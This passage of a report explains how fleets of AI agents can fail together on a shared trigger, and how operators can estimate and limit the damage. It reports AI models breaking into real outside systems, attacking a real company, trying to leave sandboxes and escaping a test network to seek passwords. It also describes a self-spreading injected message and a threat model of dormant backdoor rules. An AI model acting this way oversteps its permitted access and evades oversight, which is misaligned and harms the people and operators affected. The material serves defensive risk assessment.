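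Those repairs deal with blackouts, but other events have also left cars stuck. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, a date known in advance, stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had paused its service again after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped those cars cross the floodwater.

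### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Hospitals had a slower version of this problem in 2020. Many of them use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day:

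| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Having fewer healthy patients would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or from patients the model misjudged.

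The study can't separate those explanations because the researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct. But they note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses there reported too many. The pause relieved the nurses, but staff also lost any useful warnings from the model.

There was more warning of this surge than of Waymo's. One week after the first case, 11% of patients had an alert, and after two weeks 15% did. A hospital that tracked this share could have noticed the rise before the share doubled. Alerts generally became more common among patients at large hospitals, but small hospitals showed no consistent pattern. A tester who simulates an event in only one place may therefore miss a failure elsewhere, even if both places use the same model.

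### The false tweet of April 2013

A false report of an event can reach a whole fleet. At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Baldauf and Mollner (2016) studied what happened next in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, using trading records from Toronto. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes.

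At 1:10:02 an Associated Press reporter posted that the agency had been hacked. The Dow Jones index had lost 143 points but recovered them all by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly cut the S&P 500's value by $136.5 billion.

Some experts in Dawn's report thought that trading programs read the tweet and sold, while others thought that the programs were reacting to human traders. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) gives evidence for the second view. The market researcher Eric Hunsader found that high-speed trading firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds. He thought that people made the first trades and the programs then joined in.

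If so, people reacted to the tweet but the machines reacted to falling prices, so a tester who showed a trading program the tweet while keeping prices steady might have found nothing wrong.

Programs can also make a crisis worse by withdrawing. Baldauf and Mollner found that faster traders were better at cancelling offers with outdated prices, which left slower traders to take more of the losses. Each cancellation protected the trader who made it, just as waiting for confirmation made sense for each Waymo car, but the market needs somebody to keep offering to trade. The reaction also varied across securities. Of the 2,367 in the Toronto data, 489 fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move before the correction.

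### Do trading agents built on one language model react alike?

Agents that share a language model might behave more alike than the programs of 2013, which belonged to many firms and followed many different rules. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two stages.

The researchers first gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above, so they removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained. What remained of different models' trades moved together, more strongly for pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be.

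Shared leftovers matter because they don't average out. If each trader's leftover has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), N is the number of traders and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48. The formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for ten such traders and 0.010 for a thousand, so adding the other 990 would barely reduce it.

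In the second stage, the researchers simulated a market in one stock, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market combined copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received ordinary, mixed commentary, they kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found that language models usually kept prices near the true value, in a type of market where human traders have tended to produce bubbles and crashes.

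Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. For example, if the true value is $120 and the price is $100, an agent should buy, but an agent that believes the comments and cuts the value by 25% gets $90, so it sells. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

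| Model | Orders in the right direction, mixed commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

In this simulation, copies of one model reacted alike to the same news. This made the market more accurate when the information was good and much less accurate when it was false. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models take advice. The comments continued in every round, whereas the Associated Press hoax lasted 132 seconds. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and none of the three models is among the strongest today.

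*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models agents that manage clients' savings using the same market data and risk models. When the agents sell, prices fall, and the lower prices go into every agent's next risk check, which can lead to more selling. A test of one agent would miss this feedback because one client's sale barely moves the market.

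### Choose events by what they change

Nobody can test every possible disaster, but many disasters change the same few things. A tester can list those changes and choose at least one event for each. For the online shop with 10,000 customer-service agents, the list might begin like this:

| What changes | Example | What the agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| A rare input becomes common | A power cut stops the warehouse | Report a delay and hold refunds until the shop knows more |
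| The right answer changes | A regulator bans a product overnight | Stop selling it, even if the catalog still lists it |
| The news is false | A hacker announces that a courier has lost every parcel | Check a second source before paying |
| A tool fails | The payment service stops replying | Find out whether a payment went through before trying again |
| People can't help | A storm closes the support office | Leave risky actions undone |

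The test can then go from one copy to the whole fleet:

1. Combine changes that tend to arrive together. An earthquake can cut power, close offices and bring a flood of worried customers. In San Francisco, Waymo's own buildings lost power too, and at about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back for that reason.
2. Write down the right response to each event, including what an agent should do if it asks for help and nobody answers. That fallback has to be safe when every copy uses it. One car that stops in the road is a nuisance, but a few hundred can block a fire engine.
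3. Put one isolated copy through the event and through an ordinary day, using fake tools. Count its harmful actions, its requests for human help and its calls to each shared service, then multiply by the number of copies that the event would reach. This takes little time and would have exposed the problem in the queue example.
4. Run many copies together in one simulated world, where they share the same stock, money and helpers and each action changes what the others see. Let the event reach 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then all of it. Note the point at which waiting times start to climb.
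5. Send real staff the requests at the rate measured in step 4. Add calls from customers and emergency services, take away some of the staff, and decide beforehand how long a caller may wait. Record how soon someone notices the surge. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb.
6. After a repair, repeat the test with a different event that makes the same kind of change. The repair also changes every copy, which is one reason to use a staged rollout (releasing it to a small part of the fleet first).

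Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He and Cummings also want regulators to set extra permit requirements once a robotaxi fleet passes a certain size. Smart Cities Dive quoted a paper, co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley two months before the outage, which argued that officials should check companies' readiness before an emergency. Anyone reviewing an operator's test should ask for the largest share of the fleet it covered and the number of human helpers it assumed, because a report on how one copy behaved would not show the kind of failure that happened in San Francisco.

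### What a simulation leaves out

In early 2020 nobody knew the right response to many COVID-19 cases, so no tester could have specified the correct answers. For an event like that, a tester can only check whether the agent recognizes that it is unsure and avoids actions it can't undo. Telling it to ask a person whenever it is unsure brings back the queue of requests for human help, because a new kind of event will make every copy unsure at once.

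People are hard to simulate too. Customers may panic or find ways around a slow service, and staff in a drill know that the emergency isn't real. An operator also can't reproduce the surge of requests that a real disaster might bring from its provider's other customers. If those customers' agents call the same courier or payment company as the operator's agents, that company's service could fail under a load that the operator's own fleet would never produce.

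The agents may also notice that the event is fake. If an agent searches for news of an invented power cut and finds none, it has good reason to doubt the story, so the tester has to supply search results that match. Even matching results may not convince the agent, since one user found Gemini 3 Pro treating real news as part of a test.

Replaying a real event avoids some of these problems because the records include what people did. But a recent model may remember how the event turned out, as it may in a date sweep that includes past dates. Changing the names, place and date makes this less likely, and so does reversing an important fact. In a replay of the 2013 hoax, for example, the tester could end half of the runs with confirmation that the explosions were real. An agent that ignores the first report in every run probably remembers the hoax, and it would wrongly ignore a true report.

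## Estimate how many copies would act and how fast

Once a test has found a shared flaw, the operator needs to know how many copies would do damage if the trigger occurred, and how much damage they could do before anyone stopped them. The calculation is simple, but some of the numbers in it are guesses.

### Same average, different worst day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the company will average one a day. Some days will have none and some will have three or four, but the chance of ten or more in one day is about 1 in 9 million.

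Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared trigger, which occurs on 1 day in 10,000 and makes all 10,000 agents fail. Each agent still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, so the average is still one failure a day. But almost every day passes without a failure, and about once every 27 years all the agents fail together.

In most of those years, the fleet with the shared trigger looks safer. It has a 96% chance of having no failures in a given year, while a fleet with separate faults would have about 365 failures. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no shared flaw.

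Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The variance of the daily number of failures is:

Variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

N is the number of agents, p is the chance that any one of them fails on a given day, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two agents. If the faults are separate, r is 0, and if the agents always fail together, it is 1. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is a number of failures. For the company's 10,000 agents:

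| Correlation r | Standard deviation, in failures per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 |

When failures are rare, the correlation r is roughly the chance that a second agent fails on a day when one already has. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if the agents failed independently.

The variance doesn't show how bad the worst day could be. With r at about 0.01, the company might have 100 failures on one day in 100 and none on the others. Or it might have about one independent failure a day, plus a trigger that makes all 10,000 agents fail on one day in a million. The average and variance are nearly the same in both cases, but only in the second could a single day's failures destroy the company.

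There is some evidence that correlations between pairs can understate how often many instances act at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all got the same 17 of 330 math questions wrong. That is 5.2% of the questions, whereas a calculation based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The excess also appeared on other open-ended math questions but not across other subjects, so it may not apply to agents at work.

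### How closely two copies fail together

The best measurement of r for copies of one model comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. The researchers gave 6,000 tasks to a pair of agents running the same small Mistral model. One agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, a correlation of 0.92.

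One agent in each pair passed its work to the other, so some of the overlap in their failures could have come from the first agent's mistakes. But in another arrangement, two copies that never saw each other's work both failed about 84% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap but didn't eliminate it. Whether that model came from the same company or a different one made no consistent difference.

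Using 0.92 in the formula for a whole fleet would be a mistake. Both agents had the same task each time, and differences in task difficulty alone make failures coincide. Agents with different jobs should have a much lower correlation on an ordinary day. The 0.92 also comes from common failures at ordinary work, and nobody knows whether rare, destructive failures overlap as much.

### From one trigger to a number of actions

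For a single trigger, the operator can estimate the damage more directly:

Actions = N × f × v × T

Here f is the responding fraction, the share of agents that take the harmful action; v is the number of harmful actions each responding agent takes per minute; and T is the number of minutes before someone stops them. If 30% of 10,000 agents each take one irreversible action a minute for 15 minutes, they take 45,000 actions.

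The responding fraction is easier to estimate in steps. Of the 10,000 agents, perhaps 9,000 receive the trigger, 4,500 of those have permission to do the damage, and 3,000 of those do it. Each step counts only the agents left from the previous step, so the operator doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent.

The calculation so far assumes that all the agents start together. If the trigger reaches them evenly over a longer period, and staff stop the whole fleet 15 minutes after the first agent acts, the damage falls quickly:

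| Time for the trigger to reach everyone | Agents that act before the stop | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 750 | 5,625 |
| 8 hours | 94 | 703 |

A slow arrival can also make the problem harder to notice, because fewer agents fail in the first few minutes. In the eight-hour case, if staff took an hour to stop the fleet instead of 15 minutes, the total would rise from 703 actions to 11,250. That is 16 times as many actions for four times the delay, because more agents join in while those that have already started keep going.

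Fifteen minutes to stop the agents may be optimistic. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its robotaxis after their requests for help began to climb. With that delay, 3,000 agents that started together and each took one action per minute would take 165,000 actions.

Some agents might stop by themselves. One of Anthropic's research models recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If agents had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half would stop within about 120 actions. But if agents that continued once kept continuing for the same reasons, most might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

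### Is one action a minute realistic?

The three runs that Anthropic studied most closely had between 1,329 and 2,074 actions each, and the runs in its incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gives between 0.7 and 3.5 actions a minute. Most of those actions did no damage, so one irreversible action a minute is a high estimate for an agent that first has to gain access to a system.

That figure could be far too low for an agent that already has access. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code allegedly wiped out 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes. That is more files than there were actions in the 15-minute example, and only one agent was involved. A single command can delete a whole folder, so an operator should count the records, files or payments at risk as well as the commands.

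The number of irreversible actions also depends on the type of flaw. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If a flaw makes agents do their usual work badly without changing their mix of actions, about 360 of the 45,000 actions in the example would be irreversible. For all 45,000 to be irreversible, the flaw would have to make agents do something destructive every minute.

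### What lowers the responding fraction

A harmful action can be extremely rare overall but common under particular conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. But when its researchers recreated the kind of hacking exercise involved, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. An operator who used the overall rate to estimate what fraction of agents would respond to a trigger would expect almost none to act.

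The fraction also depends on the situation. Anthropic ran a second test with coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code:

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

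Sonnet 4.6 was the least harmful of these four models in the hacking exercise but the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, so a fraction measured with one trigger can be badly wrong for another. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm in the hacking exercise, so those rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a lower overall figure from a real exercise. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, or 8%, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. But the runs covered seven models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). Mythos 5 must therefore have acted in at least eight of the ten runs.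 If each model had an equal share of the 122 runs, Mythos 5 acted in about half of its own.

Random sampling of the model's words lowers the fraction of agents that act, but the total remains predictable. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 30% chance of acting, the number that act will almost always be between 2,900 and 3,100. Repeated exposure raises the fraction. If a date gives an agent a 5% chance of failing on each job, and the agent does 20 jobs that day, its chance of failing at least once is 64%.

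Randomness also doesn't guarantee variety. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Even changing the programming language may not be enough. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs that agents wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust, and found 81 pairs in different languages with identical failures, though many other pairs failed differently.

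Instructions can greatly change how many copies act. Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company it later attacked. The model interacted with the company's site in about 69% of replays, although in most of those it only read the site. The rate fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade access in a message.

An instruction's effect also depends on how recently the model read it. Partway through Mythos 5's attack, Anthropic reminded the model to stay within the task's limits. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since reading it. A test that gives every agent a fresh prompt may therefore underestimate how many would act in the middle of a long job.

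**Missing permissions.** Anthropic estimated that 80% of the actions in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgments from limited information in late 2025 and early 2026. The percentages count actions rather than agents, so a few busy agents could account for many of the actions. An operator can get a better estimate by counting the agents whose logins allow each harmful action. Caps on those actions would lower v even for agents that have permission.

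### Why planted triggers may give too high a figure

The SilentCall agents responded to their trigger date more than 99% of the time because researchers had trained them to. Matsuoka describes another experiment in which researchers used 2,500 training examples for each trigger pattern and got the planted behavior more than 94% of the time. People who plant a trigger can keep training the model until the trigger works.

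Nobody tunes an accidental flaw this way, so it may depend on the wording of a request or on several conditions that rarely occur together. The agents it affects may also make different mistakes instead of all issuing the same command. For example, the model trained on recipes for poisonous fish dishes gave malicious answers to a bored user on a fishing trip only 8.7% of the time.

But an unplanted flaw can also produce a high rate, such as the 82% for Mythos 5, at least when a tester is looking for the conditions that trigger it. An operator might use 99% as a worst case and base its main estimate on tests of its own agents.

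### How likely is the full sequence?

Matsuoka analyzes a sequence that starts with a dormant destructive rule, which might be in a model's weights, a shared memory or an installed skill. The rule has to reach many agents and survive until something activates it. The agents then need permission to destroy something valuable, and the people in charge have to fail to contain the damage or recover from it.

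Researchers have shown most of these parts separately in experiments, and some have occurred in real attacks. In November 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 software packages that together had more than 20 million downloads a week. It stole passwords and was designed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. It was ordinary malicious code that didn't need an AI model to spread.

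Matsuoka found no public case of the full sequence in the evidence he reviewed through 5 August 2026, and no confirmed backdoor in the weights of a released model. Later cases with many victims did not follow this sequence. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, describes a criminal who used AI agents to attack more than 100 companies, but a person was directing the agents, so they didn't need a dormant rule.

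*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the AI security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The total doesn't show whether any of them happened at the same time for the same reason.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such disasters are rare. If agents with wide permissions have been in common use for two years, and such disasters happen at a steady rate, then two years without one would only rule out rates above about 1.5 a year, with 95% confidence. The number of agents has also been growing, so past months are a poor guide to future ones.

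Showing that each condition can be met doesn't show that all six will be met together. Multiplying a guessed probability for each condition gives a result that depends heavily on the guesses. If each is 50%, the result is 1.6%, and if each is 90%, it is 53%. Multiplying this way also assumes that the conditions are independent, which they aren't, because a popular agent product might supply both the wide reach and the permissions. Matsuoka declines to calculate a probability, partly because the experiments used such different scales and settings. He concludes that the threat is technically credible but does not predict that it will happen.

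That seems right for his sequence, which is only one kind of shared trigger. A misread date or a power cut can set off a flaw without anyone planting a destructive rule, and fuel pumps and robotaxis have already had less harmful failures of this kind. An operator should therefore estimate common, limited failures separately from a rare disaster.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Best available evidence | How far to trust it |
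|---|---|---|
| Number of agents and their permissions | The operator's own records | Measured, if the records are current |
| Correlation between copies | 0.92 for two copies of a small model | Measured for ordinary failures on identical tasks |
| Responding fraction | 12% to 82% across eight Claude models in the hacking exercise | Measured there, a guess for other triggers |
| Actions per minute | 0.7 to 3.5 in Anthropic's incidents | Rough, and too low for bulk deletion |
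| Spread of arrival | Clocks and logs | Measurable for dates and files, a guess for news |
| Delay before shutdown | A timed drill | A guess until someone runs the drill |
| Chance that a trigger arrives | The calendar, for known dates | A guess for most other events |

An operator should calculate both a low and a high case. Suppose 10,000 agents all start together. If 12% respond, each takes 0.7 harmful actions a minute, and stopping them takes 5 minutes, they take about 4,200 harmful actions. If 82% respond, each takes 3.5 a minute, and stopping them takes 55 minutes, the total is about 1.6 million. The delay in stopping them contributes more to that gap than either of the other two inputs, and the operator can measure it in a drill instead of guessing.

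## Limit what one trigger can do before it arrives

However quickly staff stop a fleet, the agents can do some harm first. An operator can reduce that harm in advance by having fewer copies meet the trigger at once, or by letting each copy do less. Most measures work against some triggers and do nothing against others:

| Measure | Fault that shows on release | Known date | Scheduled job | Unforeseen event |
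|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Catches most | Helps only if the date falls during the rollout | Helps if the job has just changed | No help |
| Test group with its clock ahead | Little help | Gives early warning | Gives early warning if the date causes the fault | No help |
| Random delays | No help | No help | Spreads it out | No help |
| Permissions, backups and action caps | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
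| Different models | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help |

These entries follow from how the measures work, not from trials on live fleets.

### Staged rollouts, clocks run ahead and random delays

In a staged rollout, the online shop with 10,000 agents might give an update to 100 of them for a day, then to 1,000, then to the rest. Suppose the update causes a wrong refund in one job out of 500, and each agent does 20 jobs a day. The first 100 agents would make about four wrong refunds that day, with a 98% chance of at least one for staff to find. If all 10,000 agents had received the update at once, they would have made about 400 wrong refunds that day.

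The shop can do the same with prompts, skills and outside files. It can keep its own copy of an outside file instead of letting every agent download it from someone else's site, and give each new version to a few agents first.

But an update with a leap-day fault would pass every stage of a rollout in 2027 and still fail everywhere on 29 February 2028. To find such a fault early, the shop can keep a small test group whose clock runs two weeks ahead, so that it reaches 29 February on 15 February. The group repeats recent jobs with fake tools and with every date moved forward. A date sweep can find the same fault, but the test group runs all the time, so it always has the fleet's latest model, prompt and memory. It can also find certificates that nobody has renewed. Azure's certificates expired on 22 February 2013, and a computer with its clock two weeks ahead would have started rejecting them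 on 8 February.

A two-week lead is enough only if the repair takes less than two weeks. The group may also receive conflicting dates if the provider adds the real one, and changing the clock can't expose the group to news that hasn't happened yet.

Random delays suit jobs that start on a schedule. If each of the shop's 10,000 agents starts its nightly refund check at a random moment between 02:00 and 03:00, about 167 begin each minute. If staff stop a faulty check after 15 minutes, about 2,500 agents will have started it instead of all 10,000. The delay averages half an hour, which hardly matters for a nightly check but would annoy a customer waiting for a reply.

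For a risky date, the shop can delay what its agents are allowed to do, since delaying the start of their jobs doesn't change when midnight comes. On 1 January it could let 100 of its 10,000 agents issue refunds as usual and hold refunds from the rest until staff have checked those issued in the first hour. If the agents make a mistake about the new year, only those 100 can act on it before the check.

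### Which defenses block every route

Matsuoka's August 2026 threat model offers a way to check whether a set of defenses leaves a gap. It concerns agents that carry a dormant destructive rule. For a disaster, all six of these conditions have to hold:

1. The rule is present, whether in the model's weights, its memory or the surrounding software.
2. It stays there until its trigger arrives.
3. Something activates it.
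4. The agent has the authority to carry out the destructive action.
5. Something valuable is within reach of that authority.
6. The operator fails to contain the damage and recover from it.

The rule and its trigger also have to reach many agents, and Matsuoka describes three ways this can happen. A popular model or skill may already contain the rule when people install it, and a widely read message later activates it. Agents that were clean when installed may pick up the rule afterward, for example from shared memory, and a later message activates it. Or one agent may pass the rule or the activating message to others, like a computer worm.

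A defense is complete only if it blocks all three routes:

| What the operator blocks | Rule installed from the start | Rule picked up later | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating messages | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Spread between agents | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Activating messages and spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tampered releases and spread | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
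| Tampered releases, rules picked up later and spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any one of the six conditions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Removing a single condition is therefore enough, but some are much easier to remove than others. Showing that no harmful rule is present requires understanding everything in the weights and memory. Taking away an agent's authority is easier because ordinary software outside the model only has to block the command. Good recovery can prevent a lasting loss across the fleet, though it doesn't save the first files an agent deletes.

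An operator has fewer options against an accidental flaw than against a planted rule, because the operator cannot stop 1 January from arriving or remove a flaw that testing has not found. The operator can still work on the last three conditions: what the agents are allowed to do, what they can reach, and how well the operator can recover.

Matsuoka applies the model to four example systems. The last column extends his analysis to a date trigger:

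| System | What a dormant rule could do | If the trigger is a date |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model on one computer, with no tools | Mislead the user | Many users get bad answers on the same day |
| Agent in a sealed workspace that staff can restore | Wreck the workspace | Staff have to restore every workspace at once |
| Networked fleet with shared memory, broad permissions and no separate recovery system | Destroy data across the fleet and reinfect repaired agents | The destruction can start without any message |
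| Networked fleet with signed releases, controlled memory, narrow permissions and protected backups | Cause an isolated failure | Many agents fail together, each within narrow limits |

Matsuoka treats activating messages as blocked for the sealed agents because they have no outside connection. But a date still reaches them if the workspace has a clock. A company with a thousand sealed agents would probably lose no important data to such a trigger, but it could lose a day's work from all of them.

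Nobody has tested this analysis on a live fleet. It assumes that every action passes through the outside control, that the permissions are correct and that the agents cannot bypass them. Matsuoka proposes testing this by making one control absolute and seeing whether capable agents can get past it.

Evidence supports outside controls but also shows how they fail. In one experiment Matsuoka describes, a message designed to install itself in OpenClaw agents and spread to others succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. A sandbox stopped the full chain of infection in every test, while the most effective written warning only cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

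The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test because it involved real systems. OpenAI's agents got out of their test network through an unknown flaw in a package server. They later obtained permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code and tried to use its automated build system to find more passwords, but Hugging Face's rules on what could run there blocked the attempt. An operator should therefore have another limit in place in case the first one fails.

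### Narrow permissions and protected backups

A narrow permission for the shop's agents might allow one refund per order, up to the price of that order, to the card that paid for it. Ordinary code would check these conditions before any money moved. An agent that had lost track of the year could still refund the wrong customers, but it couldn't refund more than they had paid. If the rule were only in the agent's prompt, the flaw that caused the bad refund might also make the agent ignore it.

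Matsuoka recommends using that outside code to limit destinations, amounts and rates, and to block bulk deletion. He also recommends keeping agents that read untrusted pages separate from agents that can act. In the shop, one agent could read the courier's page and pass on only a parcel number and a status. The agent that issues refunds would never see the rest of the page, so a hidden instruction there couldn't reach it, although a false status still could.

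Strictly separating untrusted text from the control of an agent's actions can prevent useful work. CaMeL, a system that does this, completed 67% of the tasks on a standard test of agents, according to Matsuoka. Some of the other 33% would have failed even without CaMeL, so the separation accounts for only part of that 33%.

Backups make many destructive actions reversible, provided that the agents can't change the backups. The agents' logins should have no access to them or to the settings for how long they are kept. Matsuoka adds that at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration. If the shop backs up its records every hour, it could lose up to an hour's legitimate changes when it restores them. It also has to keep copies for longer than a fault might go unnoticed, because a backup made after the damage will include it. Restoring a backup can't recall an email or recover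 money that a customer has spent.

Actions that can cause irreversible harm have to be limited before they happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, in its mathematical model of a fleet, the minimum level of irreversible harm doesn't depend on controls that detect harm or on the number of agents, so a company can't reduce the risk by adding more agents.

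### A cap on irreversible actions

Limits on individual agents add up. If each of the shop's 10,000 agents may issue five refunds a day, the fleet may issue 50,000, and a shared trigger could cause all of them in one morning. A fleet-wide cap prevents this by counting all agents' irreversible actions together. A cap of 100 a minute limits the fleet to 1,500 in 15 minutes, compared with 45,000 in the earlier example.

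The cap also delays legitimate work. Suppose the shop normally needs 60 irreversible actions a minute, but needs 180 a minute for one hour after a sale. With a cap of 100, the queue grows by 80 a minute and reaches 4,800 by the end of the hour:

| Cap per minute | Most actions in 15 minutes | Longest queue after the sale | Longest wait | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 2 hours |
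| 150 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 200 | 3,000 | None | None | None |

A 48-minute wait for a refund is worth accepting to halve the damage possible under a cap of 200. For an agent that releases medicine from a hospital pharmacy, the same wait could do more harm than the fault. An operator can set separate caps for different actions and reserve some capacity for urgent ones.

During a real emergency, legitimate and harmful requests may rise together. If a storm destroys a warehouse, thousands of customers are entitled to refunds on the same day, and a cap limits those refunds as well as mistaken ones. Staff need a way to check a sample of the requests and raise the cap for that kind of request.

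Rapid growth in the queue is a useful alarm. If 3,000 agents each request one harmful action a minute, on top of the usual total of 60 legitimate requests a minute, the queue grows by 2,960 a minute. It would pass the worst queue from the sale in less than two minutes. After 15 minutes it would contain more than 44,000 requests, nearly all of them harmful, so the software must not simply process them once the fault seems to be over.

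A cap can fail in several ways. A cap that counts commands instead of files, records or money does little against bulk deletion. If each of ten regions has its own counter set to 100, the real cap is 1,000. If the counter breaks, the software should refuse irreversible actions until someone repairs it, even though this also stops legitimate work.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

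An operator could also run half the fleet on another company's model, or have that model check the original model's work. How well either plan works depends on how often the two models fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong answers. Part of that overlap is weak evidence about the models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Tieman and Markou allowed for this by using the other models' mistakes as the baseline, and still found more overlap than chance would produce.

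The most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so an operator who buys the two best models may get less variety than one who pairs the best with a weaker one. Company names are a poor guide to independence. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every model update.

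Differences in what models write are also not enough to prevent shared errors. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least. Their compression measure, which detects shared patterns in the text itself, better predicted which pairs would fail together.

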